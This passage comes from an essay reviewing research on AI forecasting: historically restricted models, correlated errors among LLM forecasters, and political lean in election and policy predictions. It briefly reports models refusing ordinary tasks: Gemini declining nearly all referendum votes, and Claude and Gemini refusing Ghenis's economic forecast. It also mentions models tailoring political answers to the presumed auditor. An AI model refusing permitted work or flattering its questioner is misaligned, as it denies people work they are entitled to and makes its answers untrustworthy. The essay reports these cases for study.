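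Differences between talkie and its twin need not come from the date of their training text. Scanning software introduced many errors into talkie's text, and the two models' texts cover different subjects. In a controlled experiment, models trained on pre-1931 text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. On average, talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the choice of subjects explain much of the rest.

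Talkie does better than the twin on text from talkie's own period. Underwood and colleagues gave each model historical passages with a missing part and several options for filling it. Talkie's base model assigned the highest probability to the correct option 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the twin. Some of this advantage comes from style, because several of the wrong options were in modern prose, which models trained on modern text tend to rate as more probable.

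The twin can't serve as a second forecaster of the Second World War, because its web training text describes the war at length. It could be useful for questions that neither collection answers, such as whether an unnamed student will pass an exam. Suppose the twin's probabilities for passing and not passing added up to more than 100%. If the other base model's did too, models could make this error without modern web text. If only the twin's did, the difference in training text would be the likely cause.

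The twin could also help to interpret the surprisingness results. If it too assigned unusually low probabilities to descriptions of events from the 1950s and 1960s, something about those descriptions would be part of the explanation. Levine and colleagues give no such results for the twin. For Llama-3.1-8B, which Luo and colleagues used as a modern comparison, surprisingness stayed roughly flat across the decades and fell slightly for recent ones. This suggests that the later descriptions are not harder for every model. But Llama, like the twin, learned both the events and the new words from its training text, so neither comparison can show which of the two made the later descriptions improbable to talkie.

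### History LLMs and a series of cutoffs

The History LLMs project is building models with several cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish, describes the project's Ranke-4B family as 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain that a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and that a model trained on modern text has the same problem. They restrict both the base training and the later fine-tuning to texts available before each cutoff.

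Göttlich described further precautions in an online discussion, *History LLMs* (iamwil, 2025). The team discards documents with doubtful dates, and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones. It also checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but none from after it. A participant in the discussion quoted the project's caveat that the models are not "perfect mirrors" of public opinion, because published text "skews educated and toward dominant viewpoints".

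Göttlich and colleagues say that such models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably than modern models do when prompted, but their article includes no scored forecasts. A useful test would be to ask each model in their series for the chance of a general European war within ten years of its training cutoff. Because the models share a size and training method, a change in the forecast between two cutoffs would mostly reflect the text added in between.

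The later models could also help test how well forecasts based on published text match public opinion. Regular opinion polls with samples meant to be representative began in the United States in the mid-1930s, and pollsters soon asked Americans whether they expected another war. Researchers could compare those answers with the forecasts of a model whose text ends in 1939. Close agreement across many questions would give some reason to trust such models on American opinion in the years before polling. Large gaps would show how far published text differed from what people told pollsters.

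## Errors that several models share

Another way to trace a forecasting error to its source is to check which other models make it. If models from different companies are wrong in the same way, the cause may be something they share, such as their training text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for shared errors in forecasts on 568 yes/no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read every question and its background and gave a single probability. All three were old models by late 2026.

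The probabilities were too high on average, with mean signed errors of +0.12 for GPT-4o, +0.07 for Claude and +0.14 for Gemini. Spiro then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' signed errors across the questions, which is 1 when the errors rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 between Gemini and each of the other two, for an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

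A tendency to say yes or an unusual set of questions could explain these positive averages. Metaculus's human forecasters also overestimated by about 7 points on the questions that resolved before November 2022, based on the paper's topic averages weighted by number of questions. Some of the models' overestimate may therefore come from the questions.

Lookahead leakage is another concern, because many of the events predate the models. Spiro removed the 154 questions (27.1%) on which all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%, and the average correlation barely changed, at 0.78. But this filter could hardly have changed the correlation, because the errors on the removed questions were all smaller than 0.05 and so contributed very little to it. The filter also discards easy questions that a model could answer confidently without leakage, and it keeps questions whose outcome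 a model has only partly memorized.

### How a shared outcome makes errors correlate

The main problem with the 0.77 figure is that Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. Every signed error is negative or zero when the event happens and positive or zero when it doesn't, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated.

Suppose that 35% of events occur, and that two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events. Each set of probabilities has a variance of 0.04, which is a typical spread of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Each forecaster's error is p − o, so its variance is 0.04 + 0.2275 = 0.2675. The two errors share only the outcome, so their covariance is 0.2275, and their correlation is

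0.2275 / 0.2675 ≈ 0.85.

Two people guessing at random in separate rooms would thus have a higher error correlation than Spiro's three models.

The models were better than random guessers, and skill lowers the baseline correlation. Suppose instead that both forecasters are calibrated, that their probabilities have a variance of 0.06, and that nothing links their forecasts except the outcome. The variance of each error is then 0.2275 − 0.06 = 0.1675. This is also the Brier score, and it is close to the three models' scores of 0.16 to 0.18. On average, each forecaster gives events that happen a probability 0.06 / 0.2275 ≈ 0.26 higher than events that don't. The average error therefore differs by 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 between the two groups, the covariance is 0.2275 × 0.74² ≈ 0.123, and the correlation is 0.123 / 0.1675, or about 0.74.

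A correlation of 0.77 is only slightly above this baseline. The comparison is rough because the models were not perfectly calibrated and the 35% is invented. Spiro reports neither the share of events that occurred nor the correlation between the forecasts themselves, and the paper has a placeholder where the link to its data should be.

Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. The comparison with models is useful only if those figures come from the same calculation on similar questions, since even random guessers would score far higher on Spiro's measure. *TimeSeek* (2026) uses a different measure, the correlation between absolute errors, which ignore the sign. It reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between models' errors and those of market prices. On that measure, the random guessers would have a correlation of about 0.34 if their probabilities averaged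 35%, and zero if they averaged 50%.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily Buy or Sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, their errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.96. Zhang uses the formula 3 / (1 + 2ρ) to calculate that the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. By the same formula, three of the random guessers above would count as 1.1 voters.

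All three models chose Buy in 155 of the 161 cases that Zhang sorted by market conditions. Identical calls must be right or wrong together, so the error correlation adds little information. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what each model's share of Buys and Sells would produce by chance, averaged 0.64, but this figure depends on a handful of Sells. The shared preference for Buy could also be sensible, because the stocks rose in 53% of cases in calm markets and 62% after a fall.

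### Comparing forecasts instead of errors

The simplest remedy is to leave out the outcome and correlate the forecasts themselves. For the random guessers, this correlation is zero. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models' forecasts of all 104 matches at the 2026 football World Cup. The models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win before each match, so the results could not have leaked into the forecasts. The average correlation between two models was 0.943.

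The amount by which averaging the seven forecasts reduces error also shows how closely they agree. The squared error of the average forecast is lower than the average squared error of the individual forecasts by exactly the variance among them, whatever the outcome. The reduction was 0.0047, summed over the three possible results, so a model's probability for each result typically differed from the group's average by only about 4 percentage points.

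Agreement between models' forecasts is not by itself evidence of a shared bias. When a strong team plays a weak one, every competent forecaster should favour the strong team. With web search, two hours before kick-off, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.497 and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498 (the worst possible score is 2). Models that agree with each other and do as well as the bookmakers may be reading the evidence correctly.

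A test for shared bias therefore has to account for the public evidence too. A market price or a human crowd's forecast from the same day can stand in for it. A researcher would use regression to predict each model's forecasts from the price, then correlate the parts the price doesn't explain. Subtracting the price from both forecasts instead would repeat the original mistake, because both differences would contain the price, just as both errors contain the outcome.

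If two models still depart from the price on the same questions, they may share either a bias or some knowledge that the market lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that the second is possible. The best mixture of its system's forecasts with prices from a set of liquid markets gave the system about a third of the weight, and was more accurate than the prices alone. Outcomes can then be used to tell shared knowledge from shared bias, by checking whether the shared departures from the price tend to be towards what happened or away from it.

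In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one benchmark with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. This method doesn't work for yes/no forecasts, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same.

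Random choice may also be too low a baseline because some questions are harder than others, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. If every question were equally hard, independent models would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. But if each is right on 95% of the easy half and 45% of the hard half, the figure rises to about 70%, even if the models are otherwise independent. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty on the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

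This correction can also hide a shared error, because Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same mistake, the question looks hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement between those models almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions and models can explain any pattern of agreement. For forecasts, a market price is safer to use than a difficulty estimate derived from the same models, as long as traders don't rely on those models.

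### Stronger evidence of shared errors

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) gives better evidence that models share errors, although its main subject is how to combine forecasts. Fifteen models from eight developers forecast 94 questions from the prediction platform Manifold Markets without searching the web. All the questions resolved after every model's knowledge cutoff, and 44 resolved yes. The average of the fifteen forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

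The average forecast ranked events that happened no higher than events that didn't, and its score implies that it was typically about 25 percentage points away from the overall rate of yes answers. Independent errors from fifteen models would mostly have cancelled, leaving the average much closer to that rate. So the models must have shared either a general lean in one direction or mistakes about particular questions, though the score alone can't show which.

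Comparing pairs of models can also be informative when every pair faces the same outcomes. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On 1,152 questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, the squared errors of pairs of Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model. The shared outcomes affect both figures, so the gap suggests that the Claude models have more in common with each other than with the Qwen models.

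Family membership alone may not explain the gap, since the correlation between the two Qwen models was only 0.56. One Qwen model was also much less accurate than the Claude models, which could lower its correlation with them. Leakage is also possible, as some Claude models may have learned the same outcomes in training. Three of the four Claude cutoffs in the researchers' table fall after June 30, one as late as January 2026, although the researchers describe these questions as later than every Claude model's cutoff.

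### Whether models inherited human biases

Spiro also compared the models' errors with those of Metaculus's human forecasters, topic by topic. The table gives the mean signed errors in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets. "Before" and "after" mean the questions resolved before or after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

| Topic | Models | People before (questions) | People after (questions) |
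|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16) | −8.1 (8) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31) | +2.7 (15) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34) | +16.8 (6) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20) | +1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

Across the five topics, the correlation between the models' errors and people's errors was 0.87 before ChatGPT (p = 0.053) and −0.28 after. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text, because the resemblance existed before people could consult ChatGPT.

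Five data points can't support much of a conclusion. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.04 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.93 to 0.80 for the second. The first correlation also depends heavily on the topic of technology, where both people and models were about 25 points too high. Without that topic, the correlation falls to 0.55 (p = 0.45). In Spiro's test, the change between the two periods was not significant (p = 0.92), and the paper calls this analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

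The averages are also uncertain. If errors are as large as Metaculus forecasters' usually are, an average over eight technology questions has a standard error of about 10 points, so much of the apparent reversal in technology, from +25.0 to −8.1, may be due to chance.

The shared outcome is a problem here too. If unusually few of the predicted technology events happened before November 2022, both people's and models' errors on that topic would be too high. The table has only one column for the models, and using it reproduces both published correlations. If that column pools the two periods, as it appears to, most of its questions come from the earlier one. The models' averages would then share far more outcomes with people's earlier errors than with their later ones, which could make the first correlation higher even if the models inherited no errors from people.

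Comparing individual forecasts would be more informative than comparing topic averages, because averages can make models look much more like human forecasters than their individual forecasts do. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compares models' forecasts of company earnings with professional analysts' forecasts for the same event. The models' forecasts fell on average at the 43rd percentile of the analysts' forecasts, close to the middle, but only 41% of them were within the analysts' range, with 35% below it and 24% above.

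Spiro also tested whether models have influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome, Spiro found that human forecasts had not moved significantly towards the models' forecasts (p = 0.36). This is weak evidence against such influence, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

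### What could cause a real overlap

Models may share a genuine error because they were trained on the same text, had similar post-training or lack the same information. If newspapers exaggerate how soon new technologies will arrive, every model trained on them may do the same. If companies reward similar styles of answer, their models may overstate probabilities in similar ways. Models with similar training cutoffs may all miss the same recent event, such as a minister's resignation, and so make the same mistake. This last explanation could apply to Douven's models because they had no access to news.

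A researcher could separate these explanations by asking base models from several companies, and their post-trained versions, about events after the latest of their training cutoffs. Each model would answer once without news and once with the same articles as the others. The researcher would then measure how much the models agree beyond what the market price explains. An error that disappears when the models receive the articles probably came from missing information. An error that remains probably came from the training text if the base models share it, and from post-training if only the post-trained versions do. Reversing the questions, so that yes becomes no, would show whether a shared tendency to say yes caused the error.

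In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions and measured how far apart their forecasts were. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Grok 4's were further from Gemini 3 Pro's, as were those of a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. Different research cannot explain this contrast, because the prompts contained the same material, and outcomes cannot explain it, because the measure uses only the forecasts.

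Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok 4 differs from the other models because its initial training was different, but they did not test this. The result for gpt-oss-120b is weak evidence that later training can make a model distinctive. However, they did not include the original version of gpt-oss-120b, which may have been just as distinctive before the later training.

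## Political lean in predictions

A language model can favour a political party by endorsing its positions, by predicting that it will win elections, or by predicting that its policies will work. Suppose a left-wing party far behind in the polls proposes a rent freeze. A model could endorse the freeze for the security it gives tenants, give the party a 10% chance of winning, and predict that the freeze will reduce the number of homes for rent. These answers are consistent, because the first is a value judgement and the other two are forecasts. People often expect their own side to do well, so a model's endorsements might still affect its forecasts, but only testing the forecasts can show whether they do.

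Most research on political lean measures which views a model endorses. In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler, Schutera and colleagues gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide, and asked "Do you agree?" All seven agreed more with left-leaning parties, and the larger models leaned further left. The researchers converted the agreement scores into an imaginary parliament, which was much further left than the one elected in 2025. This was not a forecasting error, because nobody had asked the models who would win.

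### Endorsement depends on the test

Even the political views a model endorses vary with how researchers measure them. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave models the Political Compass questionnaire in 300 configurations. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), part of the lean may also come from models tailoring their answers to the person they presume is asking.

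Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared how models answer a political questionnaire with how they vote on real referenda. He gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time, which left eight models.

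On the questionnaire, these eight models agreed most with left-wing parties. The correlation between a party's position, from left to right, and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77. On the referenda it averaged +0.34, and most of the models agreed most with the centre and centre-right parties Die Mitte and the FDP. The correlation was higher on the referenda for all eight models (p = 0.008).

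A habit of voting no explains part of the shift. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote, so it opposed change in either direction. A model that rejects everything agrees with each party as often as that party recommends voting no. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than the others, so such a model will seem to have moved away from the left.

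The other models did not vote this way, and memory may explain why for some of them. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals, and its training text probably included most of these proposals and their results. Barmettler argues that memorised results could not cause the shift, because they don't determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that repeats the results will agree most with the parties that win most often, and in Switzerland those tend to be in the centre. He found no significant drop in agreement with voters on referenda held after a model's release, but the two models he reports in detail had only eight such votes each.

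The language of the proposals also changed some answers. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh versions. A questionnaire score therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will vote on a bill, and it predicts even less reliably whether the model expects the bill to pass or to work.

### Forecasts of who will win

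The day before the 2024 US presidential election, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick published a forecast of it in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*. They asked a model what percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each state and recorded the probability it assigned to every whole number from 0 to 100. From these they calculated each candidate's chance of winning each state, and then the national result. In the forecast, Kamala Harris won in 95% of cases, and the average forecasts gave her 303 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 235. Trump won the election by 312 to 226.

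The 95% comes partly from treating the states as independent. Suppose a candidate has a 65% chance in each of seven swing states and needs four of them. If the states are independent, the chance of winning at least four is 80%. If they all go the same way, it is only 65%. Polling errors usually affect many states at once, so the true figure would be between the two.

The researchers report that models generally favoured Democrats in swing states but not in safe ones. A uniform lean could produce the same pattern. If a model gave Democrats three points too many in every state, it would predict the wrong winner in Pennsylvania but still predict an easy Republican win in Alabama. The researchers would have to compare forecast vote shares with the results in safe states to find out whether the lean disappears there.

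The forecast may not reflect a political lean. The states Joe Biden won in 2020 were worth 303 electoral votes in 2024, after the census changed the allocation, so a model that repeated the 2020 result would also have forecast 303 to 235. The model's figures for the 2020 results were off by less than half a percentage point on average. Bradshaw and colleagues also tried imaginary contests between five Republicans and five Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The model's forecasts strongly favoured the Democrats, except against Trump in 2016. Repeating the 2020 result does not explain why the forecasts favoured Democrats over other Republicans in 2016, but those contests never happened, so there is no way to tell whether the forecasts were too high for the Democrats.

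*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares forecasts from nine model configurations with five opinion polls. Cen and other researchers had collected the forecasts throughout the 2024 campaign by asking models almost daily to predict how voters would answer an exit poll question on whether they had a favourable opinion of each candidate. All nine configurations overestimated Harris's favourability on average. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave estimates above 80%. For Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Giving models internet access did not consistently improve their forecasts.

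A general habit of predicting favourable answers would have raised both candidates' figures, so it can't explain the contrast. But Parikh and colleagues warn against treating the contrast as evidence of ideology. The models were predicting other people's opinions, and they may have learned from text in which Harris's supporters were overrepresented. They also had years of coverage of Trump as a candidate, while Harris entered the race only in July 2024. The same data set includes questions about Biden, a Democrat whom the training text covered at length. If the models overestimated Biden as much as Harris, a lean towards Democrats would become more likely, but if they got him about right, lack of information about Harris would be the better explanation.

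Models can also err in opposite directions on the same election. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) describes simulations of South Korea's 2025 presidential election, in which models played voters with characteristics drawn from the census. Qwen3 gave the progressive candidate, Lee, 61.3% of the vote, and EXAONE-4.0 gave the conservative, Kim, 58.4%. The paper reports errors of 11.8 points towards Lee and 17.2 towards Kim. The simulated vote had only two candidates and the real one had more, so these figures overstate the errors. They imply real shares of 49.5% for Lee and 41.2% for Kim, which become 54.6% and 45.4% when rescaled to add up to 100%. Measured against the rescaled shares, the errors are 6.7 and 13.0 points. Lee's share still differs by about 20 points between the two models, and an unusual election cannot explain that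 difference because both simulated the same one.

### The 2026 midterms

The evidence from the US midterm elections of November 2026 is informal. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots two weeks before the vote to read the polls and betting markets and say who would win each chamber of Congress. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both. When he repeated the questions without the polls, six said that Republicans would keep the Senate.

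Democrats won both chambers, so those six Senate predictions were wrong in the Republicans' favour. A Democratic lean would produce the opposite error, but this is poor evidence of a Republican lean. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) reports that political scientists who published forecasts for the same election all expected a Democratic House, and most expected a narrow Republican victory in the Senate. The chatbots may have relied on similar considerations, such as which seats were up for election.

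When the chatbots have the polls, their agreement mostly reflects what they read. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that the final forecasts from statistical models and prediction markets gave Democrats an 84% to 98% chance of winning the House. For the Senate, two of the leading models gave them 79% and 82%, the markets about 76%, and *The Economist* roughly even odds. Naming only a winner also leaves out the probability, since a model that gives Democrats a 51% chance and one that gives them 99% will name the same party.

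Some of the answers to such polls aren't meaningful forecasts. Opper's *2026 midterm results*, a poll of 23 models on a software company's site, recorded eleven votes for a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, three for Democrats winning both, and none for Republicans winning both. The other nine were for a Republican House and a Democratic Senate, the reverse of what political scientists expected. One of those nine models, Phi-4 Multimodal, seems to have misunderstood the question, since its explanation was that Democrats "would likely field both representatives". In a separate Opper debate, *What is the most likely outcome of the 2026 U.S. midterm elections?*, all six models predicted a Democratic House and a Republican Senate. Their forecasts weren't independent, though, because they could read one another's arguments, and Gemini 3.5 Flash credited Claude Fable 5 with persuading it.

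Well-informed people also underestimated some of the winners. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters gave the Democrat who won in Iowa a 52% chance, and the market gave him 43%. A model that gave him 45% would have had a large signed error against the Democrats, even though its forecast was between the other two. Races in the same year share a national mood, so even a careful test on the midterms could not have distinguished a small lean in the model from an election that went better for Democrats than the evidence suggested.

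### Forecasts of what policies will do

In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis asked models to forecast the American economy under each possible winner of the 2024 election. Ghenis had them write a scene set in January 2026, in which a Federal Reserve economist writes up the data for 2025 after a named candidate had won. The prompt included the historical figures and instructed the model to end with a single number. Ghenis ran 500 trials for each model and measure. Claude and Gemini refused, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok all forecast better results under Harris. The table shows how the forecasts under Harris differed from those under Trump.

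| Outcome in 2025 | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per person (2017 dollars) | $388 higher | $802 higher |
| Poverty rate (percentage points) | 1.76 lower | 3.42 lower |
| Fine-particle pollution (µg/m³) | 1.26 lower | 1.51 lower |

Repeating the prompt 500 times reduces random variation, but it doesn't show whether the gaps are justified. Some difference in predicted poverty is defensible, because Harris campaigned on a larger tax credit for families with children. The models were also writing fiction about an economist, so the numbers may reflect what such a character would plausibly report.

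Another difficulty is that the winner of an election is evidence about the economy. Alexander gives the example of forecasting the economy if Democrats win in 2026. They might win because the economy is already bad, and it might stay bad for reasons unrelated to their policies. In Ghenis's experiment, this effect would favour Harris. She belonged to the governing party, which tends to do better when the economy is strong, and the figures in the prompt stopped at 2023. A model could therefore infer from her victory that 2024 had gone well, and forecast a better 2025 on that basis rather than because of her policies. Including the economic figures for 2024 in both versions of the prompt would remove much of this effect. Alexander also reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

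Researchers can score the forecasts for Trump's first year against official data, but they can't score the forecasts for Harris because she didn't take office. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions that published research has already answered. It tests whether models can predict the direction of an economic effect when supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect opposite answers. Seventeen of 20 models were more accurate when the published finding matched the interventionist expectation, and their mistakes also tended toward the interventionist answer. This is better evidence about beliefs on policy because each answer can be checked against a published finding. But some of the findings may have been in the models' training data. A tendency to answer "increases" could also contribute to the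 result if the interventionist answer was more often "increases" than "decreases".

### Partisan forecasts by human economists

Human forecasts show how large a partisan difference can be among experts. Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, drew on a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists that names its participants. They used voter registrations, political donations and partisan jobs to identify 55 forecasters affiliated with the Democrats and 56 with the Republicans. The table gives each group's average forecasts of economic growth two quarters ahead, in percent, between 1986 and 2023.

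| | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic president | 2.60 | 2.64 | −0.04 |
| Republican president | 2.68 | 3.11 | −0.44 |

The change in the difference is −0.04 − (−0.44) = 0.40 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.11. This calculation removes either group's general optimism, because each group is compared with itself. It also removes real differences between the periods, because both groups were forecasting the same economy. The researchers found no clear partisan effect on forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates.

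The 0.40 doesn't show which group was biased, since the Republicans could have been too hopeful under Republican presidents or the Democrats could have been too gloomy. The Democrats' average forecast was more accurate under presidents of both parties, which suggests that the Republicans were too hopeful. But all four recessions in the period began under Republican presidents, so anyone who was more hopeful at those times did badly.

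The same subtraction can compare two models. Grok's gap in GDP per person is $802 and GPT-4o's is $388. The difference of $414 is about 0.6% of $68,500, the example figure in Ghenis's prompt. Both models received the same history and the same two candidates, so the true effect of a Harris victory cancels out. Grok's forecasts therefore favoured Harris more than GPT-4o's did, by a margin somewhat larger than the partisan gap among economists, though the two measures of growth aren't identical. Grok's gaps were larger on all three measures, so it may just predict bigger differences between any two scenarios. A pair of scenarios without politics, such as a wet year and a dry year for farming, would test this.

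### Inferring lean from a table of errors

A method from human forecasting tournaments doesn't require anyone to know the forecasters' politics in advance. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, once collected forecasts from 500 people on 300 geopolitical questions and offered a prize for a better way of combining them. A winner of that contest, who had corrected for forecasters' political biases as well as their accuracy, later proposed measuring language models in the same way. The proposal describes an error caused by bias as

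error = C · B,

where C is the political charge of the question and B is the bias of the forecaster. A question about rain in Paris has a charge of zero, so a forecaster's politics should make no difference to the answer. Both C and B can be lists of several numbers, for example one for economic issues and one for foreign policy, in which case the formula multiplies the matching entries and adds the results.

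In this invented example, each has only one number. The last three columns show the errors of models X, Y and Z in percentage points.

| Question | C | X (B = 2) | Y (B = 1) | Z (B = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will inflation rise under a Republican president? | +6 | +12 | +6 | −6 |
| Will the Democrats win a certain Senate seat? | +3 | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| Will unemployment fall under a Republican president? | −4 | −8 | −4 | +4 |
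| Will it rain in Paris tomorrow? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher would start with only the errors. X's errors are always twice Y's, and Z's are the reverse of Y's, so a single pattern explains the whole table. Matrix factorization finds such patterns by searching for values of C and B whose products come closest to the observed errors.

The values of B can then correct forecasts of future events. Suppose X, Y and Z forecast a new event at 60%, 55% and 45%. The forecasts rise by 5 percentage points per unit of B, so the question's charge is 5. Subtracting 5 × B from each forecast gives 50% for all three.

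Real errors also include the surprise of the outcome, which is usually much larger than the bias. If the best forecast for the inflation question was 50% and inflation rose, every model's error falls by 50 points, and the three errors become −38, −44 and −56. Factorizing the raw errors would mostly recover which events happened, for the same reason that a shared outcome makes models' errors correlate. Subtracting the models' average error on each question removes this surprise. The average here is −46, which leaves +8, +2 and −10. But the subtraction also removes any lean that all three models share, so the result only shows how they differ from one another. A shared lean shows up only in the average errors over many independent questions.

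### Objections to the method

In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic objected that politics would affect the choice of questions, because people who want a model to keep a certain bias would oppose any question that might expose it. The proposer replied that biases on different issues are correlated. Views on the war in Ukraine, for example, correlate strongly with views on American domestic politics, so leaving out the questions about Ukraine would not hide a bias about it. The critic answered that factions would then fight over whole groups of related questions. Correlated biases make it harder to hide a lean by removing one topic, but they help little if one side chooses most of the questions. Each side has mistaken expectations, and a set of questions that covers only one side's mistakes will make the other side look neutral.

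The critic's second objection was that a question about inflation under the Trump administration would normally rely on that administration's own figures, and it had dismissed the head of the federal statistics bureau after a weak jobs report. A forecaster who expects high inflation may also expect the government to understate it, and the two expectations could cancel out. The proposer replied that they would rarely cancel exactly, and that a question where they nearly did would have a charge close to zero, so researchers would just need more questions. More questions would help if the problem affects only some of them. But if forecasters distrust every figure from one government, all questions that rely on its figures will have the same fault, and researchers would need an independent source, such as private price data.

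The critic also pointed out that some disagreements are only about values, since two people can expect the same results from a policy and still disagree about whether those results are good. The proposer accepted that forecasts cannot settle whether inequality is bad in itself, but argued that most political arguments are about consequences, such as the effect of inequality on growth or crime. That may be true, but a model with perfect forecasts could still favor one side when it gives advice. The method would miss this preference because it measures only errors about facts, while a questionnaire might detect it.

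### Why a factor needs a political label from outside

Factorization doesn't reveal what a pattern means. If every C and every B in the table changed sign, all the products would stay the same, so which end is left can't be determined from the products. The pattern may not be political. If "yes" was good for Democrats in most of the questions, a model that tends to predict yes would get the same kind of score as one that favours Democrats. Differences in knowledge cutoff could also split the models into groups that look like parties.

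Kay and colleagues could call the difference they found partisan because they had learned the economists' affiliations from records unrelated to the forecasts. Models have no voter registration, but researchers could put the same questions to Democratic and Republican forecasters and see where the two groups disagree. If model X's forecasts are too high mainly where Democrats forecast higher than Republicans, and too low mainly where Democrats forecast lower, that is independent evidence that its errors lean Democratic.

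Evidence could also come from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic writing. Strengthening or removing the component along that direction changed the text the model produced. If this also changed forecasts on highly charged questions but not on rain in Paris, there would be stronger evidence that the factor is political. Tam did not test forecasts, and the direction may partly reflect topics and style.

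### Exchanging the parties

A more direct test is to swap the parties and keep everything else the same. *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates how models present information about parties, includes a related test that replaces the real names with labels such as "Party A" to separate the effect of a party's identity from that of the evidence. To test forecasts, a researcher could give the model two descriptions of a race with the same polls, fundraising and past results, making the leading candidate a Democrat in one and a Republican in the other.

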